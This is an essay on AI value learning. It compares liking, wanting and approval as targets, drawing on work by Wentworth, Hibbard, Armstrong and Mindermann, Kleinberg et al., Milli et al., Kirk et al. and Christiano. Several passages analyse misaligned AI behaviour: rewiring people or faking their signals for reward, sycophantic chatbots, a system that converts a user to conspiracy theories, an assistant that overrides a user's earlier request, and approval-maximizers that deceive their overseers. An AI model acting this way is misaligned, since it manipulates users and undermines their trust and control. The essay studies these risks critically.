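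The commenter raised a harder case, a heroin user who finds nothing as yummy as heroin and lives in a society that strongly disapproves of it. He compared this man with one of Wentworth's own examples, a gay man in a society that condemns homosexuality. On Wentworth's account, both men have a value that conflicts with what others tell them to value. The commenter objected that the account can't distinguish the two men, and he thought it should. In his view, if both men wish they didn't have these desires, the heroin user is right about what he wants to want, and the gay man is mistaken. To check that this judgment didn't just reflect his approval of gay relationships, he said the same of sexual tastes that he thinks society should discourage.

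Neither Wentworth's remark that drugs can overwrite people's values nor the liking criterion distinguishes the two men, since both may take great pleasure in what they do. The commenter's distinction seems right, but applying it requires knowing when someone is wrong about his own wishes, and the strength or pleasantness of a feeling wouldn't show that.

### Reward as evidence

In 2024 Wentworth and David Lorell argued that people don't fully know their own values, and that the brain treats reward as evidence about them, much as it treats what the eyes see as evidence about the world. On this view, a person can discount a reward, just as she can discount what she sees through a distorting lens.

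A small calculation shows how this deals with artificial pleasures. Suppose a person is undecided about whether she values an activity, so the odds are even. She finds 80% of the activities she values pleasant, and 20% of those she doesn't. If this activity feels pleasant, the odds that she values it rise to four to one, or 80%. But suppose she has taken a pill that makes 99% of activities pleasant, whether or not she values them. Her pleasure is just as strong, but it is no longer evidence that she values the activity, so the odds stay even.

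This is much better than treating the feeling as the goal, and it resembles Sotala's later suggestion that feelings signal whether a person's deeper goals are being met. But it requires an observer to know which pleasures come from a distorted signal. Heroin may produce a false signal at first and, after years of use, change what the person cares about, as Wentworth supposes. These two effects could look the same to an observer, and perhaps to the user.

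The view also gives no reason to discount a pleasure because it is cruel. The feelings of a man who enjoys hurting animals may be a perfectly reliable guide to what he values.

### Cruel pleasures

Wentworth saw only practical reasons for a man who enjoys torturing animals to restrain himself. One commenter wanted the man to have simulated animals to torture, and wanted others to stop him from hurting real ones. A hedonic target would allow this, since only his pleasure counts and a convincing simulation could provide it. The liking criterion is less flexible because it counts the things people take pleasure in. If he takes pleasure in real suffering, then real suffering is among his values. Counting the things rather than the pleasure protects Anna from the pleasure machine, but it makes the criterion worse in this case.

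The usual defense of liking as the only target is that other people have values too. Wentworth said that if someone truly liked harming others, he would wish them luck in living by their values and would also try to stop them. A machine that serves many people can weigh their values by adding them up. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes a system in which each person rates every possible future from 0 to 1, and the system averages the ratings.

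Suppose a cruel spectacle raises one man's rating by 0.5 and lowers the ratings of 99 others by 0.02 each. The total falls by 1.48, so the system doesn't put on the spectacle. Now suppose that 100 people start at 0.5, and a different spectacle raises 90 of them to 0.6 and lowers the other ten, its victims, to 0. The gains add up to 9 and the losses to 5, so the system puts it on.

Hibbard knew about this danger and pointed out that the Nazis came to power in a democracy. He proposes passing each rating through a function that flattens out as ratings rise, so that raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one by the same amount. He doesn't specify the function, but with a square root, the 90 spectators gain about 6.1 in total and the ten victims lose about 7.1, so the system would not go ahead. With 95 spectators and five victims, it would.

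Such a function protects minorities only up to a point, and it doesn't protect anyone who can't rate futures. In Hibbard's system only humans rate them, so an animal's suffering counts only if it bothers enough people. People who object to cruelty mostly don't think it would become acceptable if more people enjoyed it. Their objection is a judgment about what happens to the victim, but under the liking criterion it counts only as a feeling that some people have.

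### Judging the future by present tastes

Hibbard conceded in the same book that his 2001 proposal might lead an AI to alter people so that they expressed more happiness. One of his illustrations shows a machine that is rewarded for helping a man and then operates on the man's brain so that the reward comes whether or not the machine helps him.

His solution is to use the ratings a person gives now instead of the ones she will give later. Suppose a machine could rewire Anna so that she adored her video app. The rewired Anna would rate her evenings at 1, but the present Anna rates that future at 0.1. Both would rate evenings at the piano at 0.8. A machine that maximizes Anna's future rating would therefore rewire her, while one that maximizes her present rating would leave her brain alone and help her play the piano. Rewiring her wouldn't help the second machine, because it can't change the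 rating she gives now.

Sotala's safeguard works in much the same way. It forbids the system from doing anything a person would disapprove of by her present values. Either rule would presumably protect Muehlhauser and Helm's people on the ground, since hardly anyone today would rate that future highly.

But this protection doesn't come from liking. Anna has never lived as someone who adores the app, so the machine has no pleasure reaction to that life to consult. In Hibbard's design, the machine's model of her explores a simulation of the future and rates it. The rating reflects a judgment, or perhaps anticipatory affect. A system with only a record of Anna's pleasures would have much less basis for rejecting the operation.

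With present values as the judge, the objections apply as follows.

| Objection | Hedonic target | Liking criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure without its usual causes, as in pills and experience machines | Applies | Doesn't apply, if the system understands what the person likes |
| Cruel pleasures | Applies, though a simulated victim might do | Applies, and the victim may have to be real |
| Altered tastes | Applies, unless present values can veto the change | Applies once the system updates its record of the person's values |
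| Faked signals of pleasure | Applies whenever signals are the score | Applies while the system is learning what people like |

Faked signals are a smaller problem for the criterion than for Hibbard's original machine. If the assistant uses smiles only to learn that Anna likes the piano, it gains nothing by faking smiles afterwards. But if it can influence the signs it learns from, it could still make it look as if she likes something that is easy to provide. It could also misread the signs without influencing them.

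The update in the third row is hard to avoid. Hibbard insists that the system must relearn people's values from time to time, because we wouldn't want a machine to run today's world by the prejudices of past centuries. But each time, the system learns whatever tastes people have at that point. It has no incentive to change those tastes between updates, but other things will change them, including apps whose owners profit from doing so.

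Most tastes come from outside the person. A commenter on Wentworth's post described a 12-year-old girl who loves crop tops with giant sweatpants because the older teenagers she admires wear them. Wentworth replied that this is one of her values if the clothes themselves appeal to her, but not if she is only anxious to fit in. That seems fair to the girl. But suppose the video app learns more about Anna every month, and after a year she enjoys scrolling, which she didn't before. Her pleasure is now as real as the girl's, so under the same criterion scrolling will count as one of her values at the next update. The Anna of a year ago would have objected, but the system now uses only her current tastes.

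## Can an AI system tell what people like from what they do and say?

For an AI system that follows the liking criterion, the most plentiful evidence of what people like is what they do. Apps already record users' taps, without having to stop them and ask questions. But choices reflect mistakes and temptations as well as goals. A person's words, facial expressions and pulse provide other evidence, though each can mislead.

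### Inferring goals from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning expresses the goal behind a person's actions as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. To infer this function, the system must assume something about how her rewards lead to her actions. A common assumption is that she is *noisily rational*, meaning that she picks each option with probability proportional to e^V, where V is the option's value to her. She is then most likely to pick the best option, and she makes small mistakes more often than large ones. If scrolling is worth 3 points more to Anna than playing the piano, she will scroll on about 20 nights for each night she plays, because e³ is about 20.

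People's mistakes aren't purely random. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods such as wine and chocolate. Li cites two decision experiments in which about half the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference. A system that expects only random mistakes will interpret a mistake that someone makes every day as a preference.

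Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a system could learn if it assumed nothing about people's rationality, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behavior and contains all her biases. Applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy π, which is what she would do in every possible situation, so p(R) = π.

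The system can observe only π. Even if it knows π perfectly, every reward function remains possible, because for any reward function R, some planner turns R into π. This is like knowing the product of two numbers and having to work out one of them. The resulting mistakes could be large. The system's regret is how far it falls short of the best it could have done. Whatever the system does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits her behavior would make its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

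Scientists usually handle such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and show that this doesn't help. Three absurd accounts of Anna are about as simple as any account can be:

- She is perfectly rational, and all she values in any situation is doing whatever she in fact does.
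- She values nothing, and would behave this way whatever her rewards were.
- She always does what she values least, and she disvalues everything she does.

Each account needs only a description of Anna's behavior and a few more lines of code. A sensible account is longer because it must also specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. We can't even tell whether something is good or bad for her by choosing the simplest account. If the pair (p, R) explains her behavior, so does (−p, −R), in which she has the opposite values and pursues them backward, because the two sign changes cancel.

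Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd accounts are simple, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that the sensible account is longer and support this with informal arguments. One is that people's judgments of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions, so any particular judgment adds information that isn't in the behavior.

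### Two accounts of Anna's evenings

The problem arises even with ordinary explanations. Here are two for Anna's evenings, with invented scores. In one, she is rational and values scrolling. In the other, she values the piano, but the phone on her table draws her to it for reasons unrelated to her values.

| Account | Value of scrolling | Value of the piano | Pull of the phone | Scrolling's lead | Nights she scrolls |
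|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, values scrolling | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 20 in 21 |
| Driven to scroll, values the piano | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 20 in 21 |

Suppose a woman watches videos every evening instead of playing the piano. She may prefer the videos, or she may want to play but not get around to it. Both explanations predict the same behavior, but an assistant should find her better videos if the first is true and help her get to the piano if the second is.

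An obvious test is to put the phone in a drawer. Suppose Anna then plays the piano on 20 nights out of 21. The first account could still explain this, though it seems to favor the second. Anna could still value scrolling but be too lazy to open the drawer. If the effort of opening it takes 6 points off the value of scrolling, the first account also predicts piano on 20 nights out of 21. Or she could value scrolling when the phone is within reach and the piano when it isn't, which would be odd, but her behavior doesn't rule it out.

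A normative assumption breaks the tie, in this case that choices Anna makes away from the phone show what she values better than choices she makes in front of it. People share many such assumptions, which is why they often agree about each other's motives. But this one isn't always right. A man may remember to call his mother only when he sees her photograph, and the photograph doesn't distort his values. The system would need to know which cues tempt people and which remind them of something they care about.

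The liking criterion would also break the tie in favor of the second account if the system knew that Anna enjoys the piano and doesn't enjoy the app. Knowing this would require a different kind of evidence from her choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the need for other evidence with a hand of poker. Alice holds very strong cards, and only one unlikely hand would beat her. Bob is betting with great confidence. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and believe, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his manner, that he has the better hand. Her goals in the two cases are opposite, but the call is the same. An observer who could inspect her reasoning would see whether it depended on the cards or on Bob's behavior. If Alice is human, the observer would have to look inside her brain and know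 what its activity represents.

### Faces and bodies

Facial reactions are a less useful sign of liking in adults than in rats and babies. Anna's activities would also make it hard to judge from camera footage what she likes. She probably frowns in concentration at the piano, and a silly video can make her laugh on an evening she finds dull overall.

Heart rate is easier to record, since many people already wear a device that measures it, but it can fail to reflect large differences in feeling. *Water temperature and biological sex influence cold pressor pain in healthy adults* describes a randomized trial that used icy water, a standard way to cause harmless pain, at 1, 3 and 6 °C. People endured the coldest water for 91 seconds on average and the warmest for 27 seconds longer, and they rated the coldest as clearly more painful. Their heart rate and its variability did not differ significantly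 between temperatures. Enjoyment might affect heart rate differently than pain does.

Researchers learn which pattern of brain activity goes with pleasure by comparing scans with something they already accept as a sign of it, usually what people say. Any systematic error in what people say then carries over to the pattern, and better scanners wouldn't remove it. If people rate their enjoyment too high when they like the experimenter, a system trained on those ratings will learn to overestimate their enjoyment too.

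### Enjoyment in the moment and in memory

What people say about an experience depends partly on when they say it. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), people went through two unpleasant trials. In the short trial, they held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way with the other hand, but they then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the temperature gradually rose to 15 °C, which was still painful but for most people distinctly less so. Later they chose which trial to repeat, and a significant majority chose the long one.

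The long trial contained all the pain of the short one, plus 30 seconds of milder pain. Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 at 14 °C and falls evenly to 6 as the water warms. Adding up the pain second by second gives 60 × 8 = 480 for the short trial and 480 + 30 × 7 = 690 for the long one. But if people remember roughly the average of the worst moment and the last one, the short trial scores (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 and the long one (8 + 6) / 2 = 7, so they remember the long trial as less painful. The researchers concluded that people chose it because they "liked the memory of it better than the alternative".

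This is a problem for a system that learns from choices. These people had tried both options and had every reason to choose carefully, so a system that treated them as rational would conclude that they preferred more pain. The same thing happens with decisions that matter more. Armitage (2025) notes in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* that in the colonoscopy trial, where doctors made the examination longer but its last minutes milder, the patients who had the longer version were also more likely to come back for another colonoscopy.

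Pleasant experiences follow a similar pattern. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed people pleasant and unpleasant film clips without a plot. According to *From Experience to Memory*, viewers moved a slider to show how they felt as they watched, then rated each clip as a whole. Their most extreme feeling and their feeling at the end best predicted the later rating.

So if Anna's assistant asks her each night how the evening went, it will learn to arrange evenings with one very good moment and a pleasant ending. It could raise her score for two dull hours by adding a charming video at the end, much as the doctors added a few milder final minutes. Armitage doubts that it is right for doctors to do this in secret, even to encourage people to have useful tests, because patients would probably want to know that their pain was going to last longer. Anna might also want to know that a dull evening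 was going to be prolonged.

Asking Anna at random moments avoids this problem but interrupts her. The interruption may matter less than one would expect. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* reports that in the film study, viewers gave similar overall ratings whether or not they had also rated the clips while watching. But film clips are short and demand little of viewers. A question in the middle of a difficult piece of music would probably spoil the concentration she enjoys.

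The form of the question also matters. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people's stated preferences changed depending on whether they had to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. In a famous example, people favored a medical treatment when they heard how many patients survived, and liked it less when they heard how many died, though the numbers were equivalent. Kanwal and Tran also point out that choosing can change a preference, especially a weak one, because people tend to value an option more after they have chosen it. If Anna has no strong view about jazz, asking her to choose between jazz and classical pieces may give her one.

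Neither kind of report is simply the correct one. Reports made in the moment are closer to what Berridge calls liking, because they describe a pleasure while it happens. But people also care about their memories, and someone might sensibly prefer a wet walking holiday that she will talk about for years to a pleasant week that she will forget. A system that aims at liking has to choose which kind of report to use, and the ratings don't show which to choose.

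### When longer sessions mean less benefit

Most commercial systems learn from behavior because data on it is plentiful. In *Approximating the Manifold Structure of Attributed Incentive Salience*, Bonometti, Ruiz and colleagues (2021) used records of more than three million video game players to predict how long and how intensely they would play in future. The four researchers, two of whom worked at a games company, interpreted what their model had learned as an approximation of wanting. They set liking aside because it is difficult to measure outside the laboratory. The result shows how much easier wanting is to learn at scale than liking, but records of play can't distinguish players who are hooked from players who are enjoying the game.

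Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how such a system can harm its users even if its owners want only to make them happy. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user with a reflective self and an impulsive self looks at one item after another. An item is worth v on average to her reflective self, and W is what she would have gained by spending the time elsewhere. After each item, her reflective self is still interested with probability q. With probability p, the item draws in her impulsive self, and she goes on to the next one without making a decision. They call p the content's "moreishness".

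Her reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, her impulsive self keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs her W. So the expected length of a session and the expected benefit to her are

Length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, her reflective self foresees this and doesn't open the app. The table shows what happens when v is 1.5 and W is 1.

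| Content | q | p | Session length | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 items | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.87 | 0 | 7.5 items | 3.75 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 items | 1.5 |
| Much more moreish | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 items | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.75 | Doesn't open the app | 0 |

The second and fourth rows have the same session length, but the user is better off than before in one and gets no benefit in the other. A company that sees only session lengths can't tell them apart. If it can change only p, the setting that maximizes session length always leaves her with no benefit. A slightly higher setting makes her quit altogether, so the company sees her sessions go from their longest to none.

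Moreish content can benefit people in this model. If changes that raise p also raise v, as when a series becomes both more gripping and better, the benefit rises at first and falls only when p gets high. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend that companies find out what kind of content they have, since some content, like salad, is fine to keep offering people.

The model's results depend on an openly stated normative assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. The model also doesn't quite describe Anna. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, but Anna opens it every night without expecting any benefit. The model explains why someone who meant to watch three videos watches thirty, but it doesn't explain why Anna starts watching.

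### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what Twitter's ranking system chose with what users said they wanted. Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would do things like reply, retweet or linger. In February 2023, the team recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking system would have shown each person. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed.

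Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. For each tweet, they said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They wanted to see the ranking system's choices only slightly more than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they preferred the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking system made people spend more time on the site. So the system got more of people's time by choosing tweets that they hardly preferred to the recent ones, and political tweets that they wanted to see less than the recent ones.

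The tweets chosen by the ranking system raised people's anger by 0.27 standard deviations, happiness and anxiety by 0.12 each, and sadness by 0.09. The team had expected the system to make people happier and less angry, on the theory that people return to what makes them feel good. A system that looked only for signs of happiness would have counted these results as a success.

Milli and colleagues also used each person's answers to rank the roughly 20 tweets that person had rated. The resulting lists were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. People's answers may reflect their prejudices as well as their better judgment.

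The differences are modest, and the study covers only one month. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating about 20 tweets in a row is tiring. The study is good evidence that engagement differs from what people say they want, but only indirect evidence about how it differs from liking, because asking people whether they want more of something isn't the same as asking whether they enjoyed it.

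### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct comparison, because it measured something like liking and something like wanting in the same people for a month. The study used chatbots that behave like friends, for example by joking, expressing emotions and talking about themselves. The researchers controlled this behavior by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta. They set the strength of the pattern to one of five levels, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (extremely warm).

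The main trial recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex and race. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one setting. They also randomized whether the person would talk about emotional matters or politics, and whether the chatbot would remember earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second study, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions a month later.

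To measure liking, the team asked participants after every conversation to rate how likeable and how engaging the chatbot was from 0 to 100. To measure wanting, it asked them once a week how much they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over.

| Measure (0 to 100) | Warm chatbots compared with cold ones | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 points higher | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
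| Likeable | 5.4 points higher | |
| Helpful | No reliable difference | Stable |
| Sad that the conversations are over | 6.0 points higher | Rose for everyone, faster with warm chatbots |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher | |

People got used to the warm chatbots and found them a little less engaging with each session, while they came to like the cold ones more. Over the same period, people became sadder at parting. A month of contact with the warm chatbots had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health compared with the cold ones. Moderate warmth (+0.5) was the most effective setting, and people liked the extremely warm chatbot less.

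Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of liking and wanting, like the one seen in addiction. The design is strong, since participants were randomly assigned to chatbots and few dropped out. But the study measured wanting as a conscious feeling about an ending, which is different from incentive salience. Most of the rise in that measure came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, and people can be sad at the end of a holiday they thoroughly enjoyed. The decline in liking was also small, at about 0.17 points per session on a 100-point scale, and the warm chatbots were still ahead after a month.

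The team also sorted people by whether each measure rose or fell, regardless of how much. Liking fell while wanting rose for 23%, a pattern the researchers consider a sign of dependency. That figure includes people whose ratings barely moved, so it shouldn't be read as the share who were becoming dependent. The comparison between groups is more informative. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who had a warm chatbot than among those who had a cold one, or one extra person in every 23. When people also talked about their feelings, the difference was about 9 points, or one in 11.

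The researchers also looked for a sign of attachment in behavior. At the end, participants could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. Those who did had reported much more sadness, which suggests that the weekly question measured something real. But people with warm chatbots were not reliably more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones.

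These results show a risk of learning from wanting. A system that took sadness at parting, or the intention to come back, as a sign of value would conclude that people needed warmer chatbots, though a month with one did not measurably improve their health. But learning from liking would have led to a similar chatbot. People liked the warm ones more, by the widest margin in the first session and still slightly in the last. Developers usually train chatbots on ratings of single conversations, so they would see the 11-point lead but not that most of it disappears. Measuring liking over several weeks would be more accurate, but it would still favor the warmer chatbot, which people were also sadder to lose.

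### Why a high rating may not mean enjoyment

Satisfaction ratings are the closest thing most chatbot companies have to a measure of liking, but flattery may raise them. When Kirk and colleagues made a chatbot warmer, it also became more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. On a standard test, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at a warmth setting of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. The warm chatbots got higher ratings, so some of their appeal may have been flattery.

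The trial can't show how much of people's liking for the chatbots came from flattery, because warmth and flattery increased together. Flattery can't explain all of it, since people liked the extremely warm chatbot less than the moderately warm one, even though the extremely warm one was more sycophantic. Helpfulness ratings also stayed level, which suggests that people can enjoy a chatbot's manner without overrating its usefulness. A system that asked only one general question about satisfaction couldn't separate the two.

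Suppose Anna shows an assistant a piece she has composed, and it calls the piece wonderful. She rates the conversation 9 out of 10. The rating may accurately reflect her pleasure, but the pleasure came from the praise. If the assistant records that she likes its advice on composition, it is wrong about what she likes, and the next version will praise her more. If she were asked again a month later, after playing the piece to her teacher, she might give a lower and more useful rating.

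A system can also change the person who gives the ratings. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the simple case of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how training can reward a system for changing people. In its example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he would hate at first. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates every later one +100. After three rounds the total is +100, so a system trained to maximize the sum of his ratings as he gives them will learn to convert him.

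They also describe Alice, who is in poor health and asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that people are more satisfied when it soothes their health worries than when it keeps encouraging them to eat salad, so it calms her down and orders her burgers. She ends up truly satisfied, so even a perfect measure of liking would not reveal the problem.

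## Would approval, or a mix of all three, be a better target?

Alice had asked her assistant in advance to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. That request came from her judgment of how she wanted to live, which her pleasure in the burgers didn't reflect. Approval covers such judgments, as well as Anna's visits to her sick friend, which the liking criterion leaves out. Some researchers have proposed building AI systems around approval, and others would combine it with liking and wanting.

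### The unwilling addict

The best-known account of approving comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper on free will. People have first-order desires, such as a craving for a drink, and second-order desires, which are about their first-order ones. *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift* describes an alcoholic who craves a drink and also desires not to crave it, because he knows what alcohol does to his health and happiness. In Frankfurt's terms, a person's *will* is the desire that moves him to act. If the alcoholic drinks, his will is the craving, although he wishes it weren't.

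Frankfurt's unwilling addict is in the same position. A course page at Pomona College quotes Frankfurt as saying that this man can meaningfully describe what moves him to take the drug as "a force other than his own". Frankfurt contrasts him with a *wanton*, who may also have conflicting desires but has no preference about which one he acts on. For Frankfurt, people have free will when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by.

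The unwilling addict and the wanton may take the same drug equally often and enjoy it equally. A system that learned from choices or pleasure would treat them alike, though only the unwilling addict would welcome help with stopping. Learning from approval would distinguish them. It would also identify the problem for drinkers who still enjoy drinking but don't approve of it, which the liking criterion missed.

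But Frankfurt's theory doesn't show that approval should overrule everything else. He was explaining freedom, not what is good for people, and the philosopher P. S. Greenspan connects the account with Frankfurt's argument that people can be morally responsible even when they had no alternative. The levels also don't have to stop at two. Anna disapproves of her scrolling, but she might also think she is too strict with herself and wish she cared less about spending her evenings well. If a second-order desire outranks a first-order one merely because it is about the other, then this third-order desire should outrank her disapproval, and a fourth could outrank that. Anyone who stops at the second level needs another reason to do so.

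### Assistants that do what a person would approve of

In 2014 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested a different use for approval. An overseer judges a machine's actions, rather than judging her own motives as Frankfurt's addict does. An *approval-directed agent* estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if she thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* defines the quantity to maximize as how far the operator "would consider a to be a good action, upon reflection", where *a* is the action.

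Most proposals for advanced AI give the machine a goal and let it find the best means. An approval-directed agent instead takes the actions its overseer would rate highest. If Anna oversaw such an agent and it played chess for her, it would make the moves she would judge best, even if it could find better ones. Its decisions are only as good as those of the weaker player, whether that is Anna or the agent. Christiano accepted this limit because he thought mistakes in this design would do less damage. If Anna rates actions carelessly, she gets a careless assistant and will probably notice, whereas a machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from her.

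Anna needs to choose her ratings carefully. Suppose the agent is driving towards a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Anna knows whether the bridge will collapse. If she rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If she instead rates a detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge will collapse, the agent takes the detour.

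The phrase "at length" is also a problem. Christiano worried that someone who reflected for a very long time might reach strange conclusions or stop caring about the real world. He was more comfortable with what a person would say after a few hours at her desk.

The worst danger of aiming at approval is that a machine that maximizes the rating Anna will eventually give has a reason to deceive or manipulate her. Byrnes (2026) explains this problem in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, drawing on a 2018 analysis by the researcher Abram Demski. (IDA is a training method of Christiano's that Byrnes doesn't expect to work very well.) The remedy, which Hibbard proposed, is to judge each plan by the rating Anna would give it now.

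Byrnes describes two problems that remain:

- *Anna can't check every plan.* Even a person considers several plans a second, which makes millions a year, and useful AI systems would need billions or trillions of evaluations. The machine must therefore consult a learned model of Anna, which will sometimes be wrong about her.
- *Anna may not understand the plan.* If the machine is inventing a new technology, she can't usefully approve or disapprove of most of its ideas. A machine that did only what she could judge would be much less capable than one that didn't have to ask.

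Byrnes thinks that people solve part of this problem in ordinary life. Suppose Alex takes pride in his honesty because he admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But while planning the trick, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it, which makes him less likely to do it. This shows that a mind can work partly by imagined approval. It doesn't show how to build a machine that does, and Byrnes doesn't claim to know whether the idea leads to safe AI.

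Approval-directed agents also leave the question about Anna's evenings unsettled. If the assistant asks whether she would approve of a reminder to play the piano, she has to decide how much her pleasure counts. That may be an advantage, since she is better placed to decide than a programmer. But her answer at eleven at night, with the phone in her hand, may differ from her answer at breakfast.

### Three scores instead of one

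A 2018 proposal for value learning would score liking, wanting and approving separately and then find a rule for combining the scores. It includes an example of each of the eight possible combinations.

| Liking | Wanting | Approving | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | Being in love |
| + | + | − | Eating chocolate |
| + | − | + | Many hobbies |
| + | − | − | Eating foie gras |
| − | + | + | Running, just before the runner's high |
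| − | + | − | Taking a drug one no longer enjoys |
| − | − | + | Working |
| − | − | − | Torture |

The proposal concludes from these examples that the three types are independent. They show that any of the three can be present without the others, but the types could still be related. The proposal itself allows that approving of something may make it more pleasant.

The system measures liking from people's facial expressions and body language, or from questionnaires. It infers wanting from their choices, using inverse reinforcement learning, and measures approving by asking them to rate each situation with a number. It then converts the three sets of numbers to a common scale.

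Liking is difficult to measure, and using choices as evidence of wanting is also a problem. Anna's regular visits to her friend would count as evidence that she feels a pull to go, though she feels none. One reader of the proposal gave the example of a soldier who obeys an order that he doesn't like, want or approve of. His obedience would also count as wanting.

For the combining rule, the proposal borrows three conditions from economics, voting theory and constitutional law:

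- *Unanimity.* If one situation beats another on all three scores, it must come out ahead.
- *Veto.* Approval, or a fixed set of values that works like a constitution, can block an option whatever the other scores are.
- *Inequality aversion.* The three scores shouldn't be too far apart, so an option that does fairly well on all of them is better than one that does brilliantly on two and terribly on the third.

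It then offers three rules. The *single-score rule* uses one type and ignores the others. Wanting alone describes how people act, and approving alone describes how they think they should act. The *squared-gap rule* gives each type an ideal score of 100, squares the distance from the ideal, and adds up the squares with a minus sign:

R = −(100 − L)² − (100 − W)² − (100 − A)²

Here L, W and A are the scores for liking, wanting and approving. The *staged rule* uses the lowest of the three scores until that score reaches a first threshold, then uses approval until it reaches a second, higher threshold, and then uses the average. In the proposal's example, the thresholds are −5 and 0.

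### The rules applied to Anna

Suppose Anna's scores run from −10 to 10, and that, on reflection, she thinks an hour at the piano is well spent. Her scores for liking, wanting and approving, in that order, are (−1, 8, −6) for scrolling, (7, 1, 6) for the piano and (−2, −1, 9) for the visit to her friend. The staged rule appears twice in the table below because its wording doesn't make clear whether the threshold of 0 applies to the approval score or to the lowest score. The table also shows the plain average for comparison, though it isn't one of the proposal's rules.

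| Rule | Scrolling | Piano | Visit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking only | −1 | 7 | −2 | Piano |
| Wanting only | 8 | 1 | −1 | Scrolling |
| Approving only | −6 | 6 | 9 | Visit |
| Plain average | 0.3 | 4.7 | 2 | Piano |
| Squared gaps | −29,901 | −27,286 | −28,886 | Piano |
| Staged, 0 applies to approval | −6 | 4.7 | 2 | Piano |
| Staged, 0 applies to the lowest score | −6 | 4.7 | 9 | Visit |

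The piano wins under most of the rules because it has no bad score. Scrolling wins only if wanting is all that counts. The visit wins if only approval counts, and also under one reading of the staged rule, which uses the visit's approval score of 9 because its lowest score, −2, falls between the thresholds.

These results depend on the common scale, because a plain average weights each type equally only if a point of wanting is worth as much as a point of liking. If the wanting scores counted about three times as much as the others, scrolling would beat the piano. The results also depend on the evidence used to score wanting. Suppose the system scored wanting from Anna's choices and gave the visit 6, because she always goes, and the piano −3, because she rarely plays. The visit would then average 4.3 and the piano 3.3, so the plain average would favor the visit.

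The squared-gap rule hardly differs from the average here. If you multiply out the squares, each extra point in an option's total adds 200, while the penalty for uneven scores is the sum of their squares, about 100 for each of Anna's activities. An uneven option like (10, 10, −4) beats an even one like (5, 5, 5) because its total is one point higher. With an ideal of 10 instead of 100, the even option wins, at −75 against −196. The rule favors even scores only if somebody chooses an ideal close to the scores people actually give.

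According to the proposal, both single-score rules include a veto. That is true of the approval rule, but in a system that follows only wanting, approval can't block anything, so Anna ends up scrolling.

### A better option can score lower

According to the proposal, the staged rule meets all three conditions. It fails unanimity, under either reading.

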